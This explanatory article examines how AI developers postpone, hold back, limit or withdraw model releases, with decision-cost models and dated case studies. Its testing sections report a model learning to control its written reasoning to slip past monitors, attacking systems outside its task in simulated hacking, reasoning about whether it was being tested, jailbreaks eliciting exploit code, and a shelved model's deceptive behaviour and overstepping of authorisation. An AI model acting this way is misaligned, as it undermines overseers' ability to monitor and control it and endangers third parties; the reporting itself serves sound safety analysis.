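# Delaying or cancelling an AI model release after a date has been set

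## What counts as a release commitment, and the ways to step back from one

AI developers often set a launch date for a new model before they have finished testing it for dangerous behaviour. They may give the date to the public, to business partners or only to their own staff. If the tests then reveal something alarming, the developer has to choose between keeping the date and acting on the finding by launching later, launching to fewer people, or not launching at all. How hard the choice is depends on who was expecting the model, how far along the model was in development, and what the developer proposes to change. News reports tend not to distinguish these cases clearly, so the terms need some care.

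### From pretraining to general availability

A large language model is first pretrained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. This produces its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Developers then use worked examples, human ratings and automated scoring to train the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Much of a model's behavior takes shape during this later training, so a test run on an early version measures a model that customers will never use.

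Staff usually get the model before anyone else does. During this stage, called internal deployment, employees write code with the model, run it on company systems and use it to help build its successor. This carries risks even though the public has no access, because a thief can steal the weights and the model can take unauthorised actions. In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made a separate decision about internal deployment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had limited staff use of one frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

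Safety tests run alongside these stages, with no fixed slot of their own. Testers check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it deceives its users or exceeds its instructions. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards must be in place before release.

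The release itself comes next, often in steps. A limited release gives access to selected users, or gives everyone a version with some capabilities switched off. At general availability, any customer can use the model. Some developers go further and publish open weights, which anyone can download and the developer cannot take back.

### Who was expecting the model

A release commitment is a statement or agreement that leads others to expect a model by a certain time. A specific public date exposes the developer most, because customers plan around it and everyone can see if it is missed. A public window such as "this summer" leaves more room. A model that slips from June to August still meets the commitment, although people who expected it in June may be disappointed. The developer breaks the commitment only if the window ends without a release, and it is unclear exactly when the window ends.

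A developer can also agree on a date with partners, such as a cloud company that will resell access or a software firm that has built a feature on the new model. A delay disrupts the partners' plans, and they may have a contract they can invoke, but the public may never hear about it.

Finally, an internal target is a launch date that the developer has set for itself and not announced. Missing it disappoints the staff who arranged their work around it and may leave computing capacity idle. An internal target is not a release commitment, even if it later leaks to the press, because the developer led no outsider to rely on it. But the developer will face questions after a leak, and if it confirms the date, it has made a commitment.

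One model can have several of these dates at once. Staff might be aiming for 3 March, while a partner has been told to expect the model by mid-March and the public has been told "this spring". A one-week delay would affect only the staff, while a delay to 10 April would also break the agreement with the partner but still keep the public promise. A report that a release was delayed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which date moved.

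### Five ways to step back

| Step | What the developer does | What becomes of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone | Moves the release to a later date, named or not | The developer still means to release it |
| Cancel | Decides never to release this particular model | It may stay in internal use, or its lessons may go into a successor |
| Hold back | Keeps a finished model from general availability until a condition is met, without having broken a public date | It waits, sometimes for months |
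| Limit | Opens the model to selected users only, or switches some capabilities off | Some people use it, or everyone uses part of it |
| Withdraw | Removes access after launch | Users lose something they already had |

Postponing a release means delaying it past a promised date, and is easy to confuse with holding back, where no date was promised. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose to continue internal safety testing instead of releasing it. The article mentions no promised date, so this was holding back. Had Anthropic told customers to expect Claude in August, the same choice would have been a postponement, and more awkward.

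Postponing and cancelling differ in what the developer intends, which outsiders often cannot observe. A release postponed without a new date looks like a cancelled one until the model either appears or is overtaken by its successor. A developer may also have more than one reason for holding a model back. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, cites a statement by Amodei that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. The public explanation was danger, but according to a comment reproduced in *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, Anthropic also described the model as very expensive to serve and wanted to make it more efficient before any general release. With two reasons present, the delay is weak evidence of what either alone would have led Anthropic to do.

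A developer can combine limited access with any of the other options. For example, it may postpone general availability but still give a hundred security firms access. Withdrawal works only while the model runs on servers that the developer or its partners control, so a developer can't effectively withdraw a model after openly releasing its weights.

### Two hard examples

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, drew on a Wall Street Journal report and wrote that the company had planned to release the model in October. Rai cites no earlier announcement of that plan by OpenAI and reports no private promise to partners. Unless OpenAI made such a promise, October was an internal target and OpenAI broke no release commitment.

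It is harder to say whether OpenAI delayed or cancelled the release. On 29 September, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, followed the New York Times in describing a cancellation, while Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected delays. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports a delay in its headline and a decision to "hold back" in its summary. In remarks that Rai quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to users. A model that narrowly misses a bar might clear it later, which is consistent with OpenAI holding it back. "Cancellation" would be the right word only if OpenAI had given up on this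 model for good.

The other example is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on slowing AI development published on 30 November 2026. Several outlets misreported what its six-week delay applied to. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) refers to a release in its headline, but the article describes a training delay. Johnson applied the six weeks to the public release. The headline of Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* could mean either, though the article specifies pretraining. According to the clearer agency report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January and may move it again.

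The pause on general release was a separate decision, and Scripps News reported it as one. In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. He did not say how long the pause would last. In the terms used above, Anthropic postponed an internal target for training and held back some finished models. The training target was internal because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company had seen the November date. Amodei also mentioned "pushing back some model launches", and if any of those launches had a public date, it was postponed rather than held back.

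### Delaying training and delaying release

Confusing a delay in pretraining with a delay in release matters because the two serve different purposes. When a developer delays pretraining, the new model does not exist yet, so nobody can steal it, misuse it, be deceived by it or test it. The delay therefore cannot be a response to what that model did. The developer can use the time to prepare, as Anthropic said it would by securing its weights against theft and working on alignment (getting models to act on people's intentions and values).

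When a developer delays a release, the model already exists. Customers cannot misuse it, but staff may be using it every day, and the risks of theft and of unauthorised action inside the company remain unless the developer also restricts internal deployment. However, the developer can examine the model directly, and more testing can settle specific doubts about it.

A training delay also doesn't carry over one for one into later stages. Research continues in the meantime, so the eventual run may use better methods, and the developer may shorten a later stage to catch up. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate, modelled by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that the six-week pretraining delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic also said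 it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. If it kept to that throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, Lifland expects the full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These estimates come from one group's model and are highly uncertain, but they show why the length of a delay is a poor guide to its effect, since a short wait repeated with each model can have a larger effect than a longer one that happens once.

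### The argument that announced releases rarely slip

Discussions of the subject often rely on an argument, reconstructed below, about why a developer that finds a problem would not simply launch later.

1. Postponing costs more as the date nears.
2. Decisive safety evidence often arrives late.
3. The people who decide bear more of the cost of delay than of the harm that a bad launch would do.
4. **Therefore** the launch goes ahead unless the evidence is overwhelming.

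Let D be the developer's cost of postponing, H the harm that launching might cause and postponing would prevent, s the share of that harm the developer would bear, and p the probability that the harm occurs. A developer that considers only its own losses postpones when p × s × H is greater than D. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm would be $10 billion and the developer would pay 5% of it, or $500 million. If postponing one month before the date costs $20 million, the developer should postpone once it thinks the harm is more than 4% likely. If postponing in the final week costs $100 million, the threshold is 20%. If the developer bore all of the harm, the thresholds would be 0.2% and 1%.

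Because the developer bears only a small share of the harm a release could cause, it needs stronger evidence to justify postponing at any date. The evidence must be stronger still as the release approaches, because the developer loses more by delaying. The postponement window is the period in which the developer can still postpone a release with losses it is willing to accept. It closes when no finding that could realistically turn up would be enough to justify postponing. All of this assumes that the decision-makers reason from the company's narrow interest, which is the part of the argument most open to dispute.

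The premise that stepping back becomes more damaging as the date approaches may not hold for every kind of date. With a public window, the damage from stepping back may stay the same for months and jump at the end. With a public day, it may be high as soon as the developer names the day and rise little after that. If announced launches regularly slipped by a few weeks for ordinary engineering reasons and customers didn't mind, that would be strong evidence against the premise. The stock market's reaction to Anthropic's essay is weak evidence about the effects of breaking a public date. Nolan reported that the shares rose about 7% at the opening, and WPXI reported a gain of 15.9% by the close. But index funds had to buy the shares that same day, as Tech Trenches notes, and the essay did not announce that a promised launch would be late.

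There is at least one concrete case of evidence arriving late. *El dilema de Anthropic* (Infobae, 2025), relaying a Bloomberg story, reports that in February 2025 members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less powerful than feared, and Anthropic launched it slightly late. The warning came late, but the decisive evidence was reassuring and took only days to get. One case cannot show that decisive evidence often arrives late, and late warnings make better news stories than early ones. The premise would be doubtful if developers could usually see the important problems in earlier versions of a model or during months of internal use. It would need restating if the decisive evidence mostly came after launch, because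 the developer would then be deciding whether to withdraw the model.

The same episode counts somewhat against the conclusion. Amodei was under pressure from competitors and was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He called the delay painful but accepted it because of a suspicion that fell well short of overwhelming evidence and turned out to be wrong. However, the delay was short, and Infobae mentions no public launch date.

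A delay hurts the developer commercially, but the victims of a weapon or a cyberattack would mostly be people outside the company. TIME judged that withholding Claude in 2022 probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and got the attention. Tech Trenches quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives.

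In the second essay, Amodei answers that caution also benefits a developer. He says recruits choose Anthropic because of particular responsible practices, and rivals that lose those recruits then take an interest in the same practices. Customers, he says, sometimes respond similarly. He has an obvious stake in this being true, and he supports it with his own experience of hiring but gives no figures. Stronger evidence against the premise would be courts or insurers making developers pay for a large part of the harm their models do, or a dangerous launch that lost a company more business than a late one would have. Decision-makers may also care about strangers for their own sake, in which case the 5% in the example understates what they take into account.

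None of these cases properly tests the conclusion, because no report of them identifies a public launch date that the developer then missed. A developer that expects to need more time has good reason not to announce a date. If a company did announce one, received a warning and launched anyway, outsiders would probably learn of it only if someone disclosed it. Anyone counting cases also has to define "overwhelming" beforehand. Otherwise they could attribute every delayed release to overwhelming evidence, and no delay could count against the conclusion.

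## What becomes harder to undo as launch day approaches

The argument that announced releases rarely slip starts from the claim that postponing gets harder as the date nears. Whether that is true depends on what a developer does in the last weeks before a launch. Some work only changes the model or collects evidence about it, and the developer can redo that work if it has time. The developer can't undo other steps without disappointing someone, because those steps lead people outside the company to act. For example, a customer plans a migration, a cloud company prepares to sell access, or a reporter writes a story.

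### The last weeks, step by step

Most large models are hosted, meaning they run on servers the developer or its partners control, and customers reach them over the internet. Developers order the steps before a hosted launch differently, and several steps usually overlap, but the sequence is roughly as follows.

| Step | What it commits, and to whom | What reversing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the final version | Engineers and testers start working on one checkpoint, a saved state of the model | Picking another checkpoint and repeating the work that depended on the old one |
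| Dangerous-capability tests | The results tell the developer which safeguards its own safety framework requires | Nothing to reverse, though a bad result adds work |
| Outside testing | Testers set aside time and expect answers to their findings | A new slot in their calendar and access to the new version |
| Tuning misuse filters | Engineers fit the filters to one model | Checking and perhaps retuning them for another |
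| System card, the published safety report | Nobody outside until publication, then every reader | A rewrite before publication, a dated correction after it |
| Reserving computing capacity | Other teams give up chips, or a supplier expects payment | Finding other work for the chips, or paying for idle ones |
| Cloud partners | Their engineers and sales staff prepare to offer the model | Notice, an apology and possibly compensation |
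| Customer contracts | Customers buy or plan on the strength of a promised model | Renegotiation, credits or refunds |
| Press briefings | Reporters prepare stories for a set time | Telling them, and probably reading about the delay |
| Launch event | The public has a date | A public postponement |
| Retirement date for the older model | Its users start moving their work | Extending its life and keeping chips for it |
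| Staged switch-on | Each group of users gets access in turn | Stopping before the next group, or taking access away |

Developers save checkpoints throughout training, so they can easily go back to an earlier version of a model. It is harder to redo or recheck the work that people have since built on the chosen version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity that suggest it is about to produce something harmful. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each one. A developer that switches versions late has to check at least that its classifiers still work.

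A developer can adjust a filter's strictness both before and after launch, but loosening it is easier than tightening it. Customers welcome a more permissive filter, whereas a stricter one may break something they have already built. A developer with late doubts therefore has reason to start strict, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved GPT-6.1. Two days before launch, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards would initially cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might block legitimate work.

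A late safeguard can also leave a developer short of computing capacity. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models during training and testing took roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. It later put similar monitoring on the public version of Astra. If monitoring a public model took the same share, a developer that had reserved 10,000 chips for a launch would need another 2,000 or have to serve fewer customers. Unused chips are less of a problem because the developer can use them for research or to run the older model.

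Outsiders can't easily judge how hard the commercial steps are to undo. OpenAI said customers would be able to get Astra through two cloud services, Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock. Both providers presumably had to prepare, but such contracts are usually confidential. A delay might have led to a penalty for OpenAI, or only to some awkwardness with the providers.

Very little of this is technically hard to reverse for a hosted model. Launching means sending customers' requests to the new model, and if the developer decides against it, the requests keep going to the old one. The serious obstacles are promises. The harm from breaking them depends on how many the developer has made by the time it decides. This is separate from the business it loses while customers wait, which depends mostly on how long the delay lasts.

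In the earlier illustration, postponing cost $20 million if the developer decided a month before the date and $100 million if it decided in the final week. If lost business made up $15 million of the cost in both cases, broken promises would account for the remaining $5 million and $85 million. On this view, the cost rises in jumps, such as when a partner signs or an invitation goes out, and a developer that has told nobody could postpone fairly cheaply on the last day. Timing still matters a little, since deciding early gives the developer more time to find other uses for its chips and staff.

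### Why safety evidence comes late

Many tests have to wait for a near-final version of the model because its abilities can change late in training. Astra, for example, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI monitors that reasoning for signs of misconduct. A model that can control what it writes there could leave those signs out. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to do this grew during reinforcement learning, the late stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score.

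The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra followed a constraint on how it wrote its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who tested Astra halfway through reinforcement learning would probably have trusted the monitors too much.

Safety training can also distort the results of later tests. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge whose lack could hold up someone trying to make a biological weapon, and used an expert score of 80% as its warning threshold. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many of the questions. Counting each refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. The adjusted figure is an upper bound, so Astra's real ability could be above or below the threshold. For its most serious biological tests, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of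 the model, which does not refuse. This largely avoids the problem but requires producing and testing an extra version.

Safeguard tests have to wait even longer, because nobody can attack a filter until engineers have added it to the model. If an attack succeeds, the engineers have to fix the weakness and then test the fix. OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra found new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. These jailbreaks got Astra to help write exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). OpenAI added countermeasures and was still testing them against further attacks when it published the system card.

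Outside testing tends to come near the end of this process. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In simulated hacking exercises, UK AISI found that the model attacked targets outside its task, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly. Astra often considered whether the setting was simulated, and UK AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI wrote up the results for launch.

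When a developer changes the model after this testing, the earlier results lose some of their value. Suppose testing has lowered the estimated chance of a serious flaw from 30% to 5%, and a late change then has a one-in-ten chance of altering the model enough to make the tests worthless. The estimate rises to 7.5% (nine-tenths of 5% plus one-tenth of 30%). Automated tests are quick to repeat, and OpenAI reran its collection of known jailbreaks on Astra for this reason. Tests that need expert supervision take longer to repeat.

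Even those tests can be quick once the right version exists. In one trial behind OpenAI's judgement of Astra's hacking ability, the model found a way to take over a widely used browser after 29 hours. Experts noticed that the browser build lacked some of its normal protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The extra tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 took less than a week. A short postponement can therefore be enough to answer a specific question, but a search for unknown problems could continue indefinitely.

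### GPT-6 Astra, from 7 August to 3 September 2026

OpenAI published an unusually full record of the four weeks before Astra's launch. Nearly all of it is the company's own account, but the posts are dated, so readers can see which choices OpenAI still had at each point.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking set by OpenAI's safety framework. It had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. A model is at that level if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

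OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said that government agencies and outside organisations would test the model. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. A planned delay suggests there was a target date, but OpenAI had not made one public and had described Astra only as "upcoming", so it could still have postponed, restricted or cancelled the release without breaking a public promise. The announcement also created some pressure against a quick launch, because OpenAI could hardly release Astra a week after such a warning without explaining what had changed.

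On 18 August, many Astra workloads had not yet moved to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety work first. The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until it restarted on 28 August. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold was a training delay. OpenAI described the security work as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had not yet announced a release date and still had all the options it had on 7 August.

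On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical level and wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the past several weeks. It now believed that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for launch, and it planned to release the model "soon". Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking functions at first. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, explained the finding to reporters the same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

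The exact date and the size of each stage were still open. OpenAI was running a new round of attacks on its safeguards and had not published the system card, so a bad result could still have changed the plan. But cancelling had become much harder, because OpenAI had told the public that the model was fit for release and would have had to explain why it no longer thought so.

By 3 September, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had made a recommendation based on an internal report about the safeguards, and the company's leadership had decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The rollout began that day with a limited set of organisations. The launch post, quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), promised paying ChatGPT users access "over the coming days". At the launch briefing described in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg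 Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). After that claim, OpenAI couldn't withdraw the model without attracting public attention.

OpenAI could still stop before releasing the model to the next group of users, but it had now committed to releasing it to all its paying customers within days. It had more freedom over the most dangerous functions, which were restricted, because it could launch to the public and decide about those later. According to The Next Web (2026), the released model refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, and businesses had to switch Astra on themselves. In OpenAI's tests, the model completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits in its standard configuration and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted security specialists.

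The confirmation came only two days before the launch. If OpenAI had waited for it, the company would have had to start most of its extra security work in September or launch without it. It gained 25 days by acting when it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI slowed down on preliminary results, which counts against the idea that a launch goes ahead unless the evidence is overwhelming. However, it had no public launch date to miss, and it is unclear from the record what it would have done if the last round of attacks had gone badly on 2 September.

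The evidence continued to change after launch. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to stress that not having observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reasoned about being graded. On 22 September it corrected some health-related scores after finding a configuration error. OpenAI could easily amend the system card, but many customers had already decided by then whether to use the model.

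### Withdrawing a hosted model

A developer can remove a hosted model after launch, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. It can also restore an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI undid an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Because the previous version was still available, customers kept a product they already knew. Withdrawing a model stops further use but can't reverse what people have already done with it, such as finding a flaw in someone's software.

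A release also becomes harder to undo as people come to depend on the model. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI retired GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT at the same time. It gave no notice period (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*), and users lost the old models as soon as their accounts received the new one.

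Protests began within hours. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts under the hashtag #Keep4o from the following week. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% expressed a personal attachment to it. One creative professional called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". The posts were all in English and came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages are a poor guide to ChatGPT's users in general. OpenAI changed course without waiting for a majority to complain. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August it was available to all paying users.

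OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT quickly, partly because it had never stopped running the model. Software developers could still use it through the API, the interface that connects other programs to OpenAI's models, so the company mainly had to restore the option in ChatGPT and find the capacity to serve it. Removing the model had been just as easy technically, but OpenAI had underestimated how many people had arranged their work, or part of their lives, around it.

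Just before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It did not present its removal of GPT-4o as a safety measure, and it brought the model back despite these concerns after users objected. A developer that launches a model it has doubts about, because it can always withdraw the model later, should expect similar resistance, and the users most attached to the model may be among those it serves worst.

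Altman had also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, which limited how abruptly OpenAI could remove a model next time. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said the users who had wanted the model back had needed more time to move their work and liked its warmth. It added that newer models now met those needs and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again (Fortune, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, about six months after it first removed the model.

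Retiring an old model also makes it harder for a developer to withdraw the new one. If GPT-5 had proved dangerous in its first week, OpenAI could have sent users back to GPT-4o because it was still running. If the company had deleted GPT-4o or given all its chips to GPT-5, withdrawing GPT-5 would have left many people with nothing comparable. Keeping both models running preserves that option, but the developer has to pay for the capacity.

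### Open weights

A developer can't fully withdraw a model once it has released the weights openly. It can take down its own download page and ask other sites to do the same, but people can keep running the copies they have and pass them on.

Anyone with a copy can also train the model further, which can weaken or remove its refusals. The download does not include the filters a developer runs on its own servers. Most of the protections OpenAI relied on for Astra, including monitoring, account bans and separate access for vetted security specialists, depend on requests passing through systems OpenAI controls. An open-weight release would leave only the safety training inside the model, which a skilled user could try to undo.

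A developer cannot recall open weights once it has released them, so any delay has to come before release. Until then, it can hold the weights back while it tests the model further, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2025, or offer the model as a hosted service for a few months and watch how people use it. If it finds a problem the day after release, it can only warn the public or release a safer successor.

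## Weighing more testing against a promised date

A developer that finds a problem close to launch has to decide how many days of delay more testing is worth. Software companies have long faced the same question, and researchers published formulas for answering it around 1980. The formulas fit AI poorly in some respects, but they show how a promised date changes the best decision, even for a developer with no bias towards launching.

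### The best day to stop testing

Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, described how testers find faults in a program. They assumed that the number found each day is proportional to the number remaining, so discovery is quick at first and slows as the faults run out. The expected number found by day T is

m(T) = a(1 − e^(−bT))

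where a is the expected number of faults at the start and b is the daily rate at which testers find each one that remains.

In 1980 the same two researchers added costs. Fixing a fault costs c1 before release and a larger amount, c2, after it. Each day of testing costs c3. If customers use the product long enough to run into everything the testers missed, the total cost is

C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·(a − m(T)) + c3·T

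Every fault that testers find before release saves c2 − c1. Testing is worthwhile as long as a day's findings save more than the day costs, and the two become equal on day

T* = (1/b)·ln(ab(c2 − c1)/c3)

Suppose a = 100, b = 0.05 a day, c1 = 1, c2 = 10 and c3 = 5, with costs in thousands of dollars. Testers find about five faults on the first day, which saves 45 and costs 5. By day 44 they find roughly one fault every two days, and the daily saving has fallen to 5, equal to the daily cost. The best release day is therefore about day 44, with 11 faults left. More testing could find most of those, but it would cost more than it saved.

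A developer can also set a launch criterion in advance, such as a standard the product must meet before release, whatever the cost. Yamada and Osaki (1989), in *Optimal Release Problems Based on Software Reliability Growth Models*, calculated the best release day for software that must have a given chance of running for a given time without failure. The developer releases on the cheapest day or the first day that meets the standard, whichever is later. In their example, the cheapest day is day 44, but software released then has only about a 1% chance of running for its first ten days without failure. Requiring a 90% chance would move the release to about day 118. Two developers with identical test results could therefore choose dates more than two months apart if one minimised cost and the other had to meet the standard.

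### Adding a promised date

According to Chang's *A Sequential Software Release Policy* (2004), Yamada and colleagues extended the problem in 1984 to software with a scheduled delivery date. *Optimal Release Policies of Software System with Scheduled Delivery Time* (1986) and Tanaka, Yamada and Ichimori's *Optimal Software Testing-Effort Allocation Policies Based on Optimal Release Problem with Delivery-Delay* (1995) both used a penalty proportional to the delay. Suppose the developer in the example has promised day 20.

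| Penalty for each late day | Best release day | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 11 |
| 5 | 30 | 22 |
| 10 | 22 | 33 |
| Above about 11.6 | 20 | 37 |

On day 20, another day of testing would save about 16.6 and cost 5. If the late penalty is more than the difference of 11.6, the developer does best to launch on the promised day, even with more than three times as many faults as it would otherwise have accepted. Launching with known problems is therefore not by itself evidence of bad judgement on the day, since the mistake may have been promising day 20.

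Yamada and colleagues also considered an uncertain delivery date, which reasonably describes a public window such as "this summer". If customers are equally likely to lose patience after day 20 or day 40, a penalty of 10 a day becomes an expected penalty of 5 a day between those days, and the best release date is day 30.

The penalty may also be fixed, however long the delay, such as the embarrassment of cancelling a launch event. The total loss is 531 for launching on day 20 and 420, before the penalty, for launching on day 44. The developer should keep the date if the penalty is more than 111, and otherwise take all 24 extra days. A short delay is a poor choice because it brings the full penalty and little extra testing. Real promises probably carry both kinds of penalty.

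These calculations assume that the developer knows roughly how many faults there are and how fast testers will find them. Chang's own method drops that assumption and recalculates the stopping time after every failure. If the software fails again before that time, testing continues. Otherwise, the developer releases it. Chang tried this on a published failure record from one software system. Testing ended after six failures with one set of costs, but continued through 52 when Chang cut the cost of testing time to a tenth.

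The cost of testing time can include more than testers' wages. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (Dalal and Mallows, 1990) also counts business lost because testing continues. Promising a date raises a developer's cost of testing time, so under Chang's method the developer would stop testing sooner on the same evidence.

### One suspected serious flaw

A late safety warning usually concerns one possible flaw rather than dozens of ordinary faults. The developer can then use the threshold rule from the argument about announced releases, with one addition, and postpone if

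p·r·H > D

Here p is the probability that the flaw exists, and the new term, r, is the chance that the delay removes it. H is still the harm and D is still the cost of the delay, and for now the developer bears all of the harm. Suppose r is 0.5 and H is $2 billion. If the delay costs $20 million, the developer should postpone when it thinks the flaw is more than 2% likely. If the delay costs $200 million, as it might once the developer has made more promises, the threshold is 20%.

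The variable r is easy to overlook. Extra time helps only if testers can find the flaw and the developer then fixes it or decides not to launch. So r can be high when testers have a specific question to answer, like the one that delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and close to zero when there is only a vague worry that something may be wrong.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats a similar quantity, the protection gained from a month of safety research, as the main unknown in slowing AI development as a whole. Gan considers a regulator that wants to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. In one scenario, safety research has to make the final system 57 times less dangerous, or halve the danger nearly six times. With all of a company's computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months,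 so the work takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If the research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the regulator could not meet both aims. Nobody has measured how productive the research is, so Gan based the scenario on a forecasting group's judgements.

The right length for a delay depends on how quickly r, the chance that testing finds the flaw if it exists, rises. If testers find the suspected flaw at a rate of 0.05 a day, r reaches 0.5 after 14 days. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw exists and each day of delay costs $2 million. The first day of testing reduces the expected harm by about $10 million, and each later day reduces it by less. After 32 days, the daily reduction falls to $2 million, the same as the cost of a day's delay, so the developer should stop testing.

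H should include only harm that the delay would prevent. A delay prevents less harm if attackers can soon get an equally capable model elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models in July 2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker who needs the latest capability might have to wait that long, but one with simpler needs may already have a substitute.

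A delay can also reduce harm without changing the AI model, if defenders get early access and use the time to fix their systems. In Commey's model, this works only if defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of working. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) is more favourable to early access. In its simulated contest between attackers and defenders, giving defenders the newest model first was the developer's best choice across the range of costs examined. Both results depend heavily on assumptions about how fast each side can act.

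### Harm the developer does not pay for

The examples so far assume that the developer pays for all the damage its product does. In the software example, suppose customers bear half the cost of each fault found after release, so the developer pays 5 instead of 10. Its best release day then moves from day 44 to day 28. If it pays only 2, the formula gives day 0, and the developer saves money by doing no testing.

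The same thing happens with one serious flaw. Suppose the developer bears a tenth of the $2 billion.

| Cost of the delay | Postpone if it bears all the harm | Postpone if it bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Above 2% | Above 20% |
| $200 million | Above 20% | Never |

In the last case, even if the flaw certainly existed, the developer's expected loss would be $100 million, half the cost of the delay. The length of a delay changes just as abruptly. In the example where 32 days was best, the first day of testing is worth $1 million to a developer that bears a tenth of the harm. That day costs $2 million, so the developer does not delay at all.

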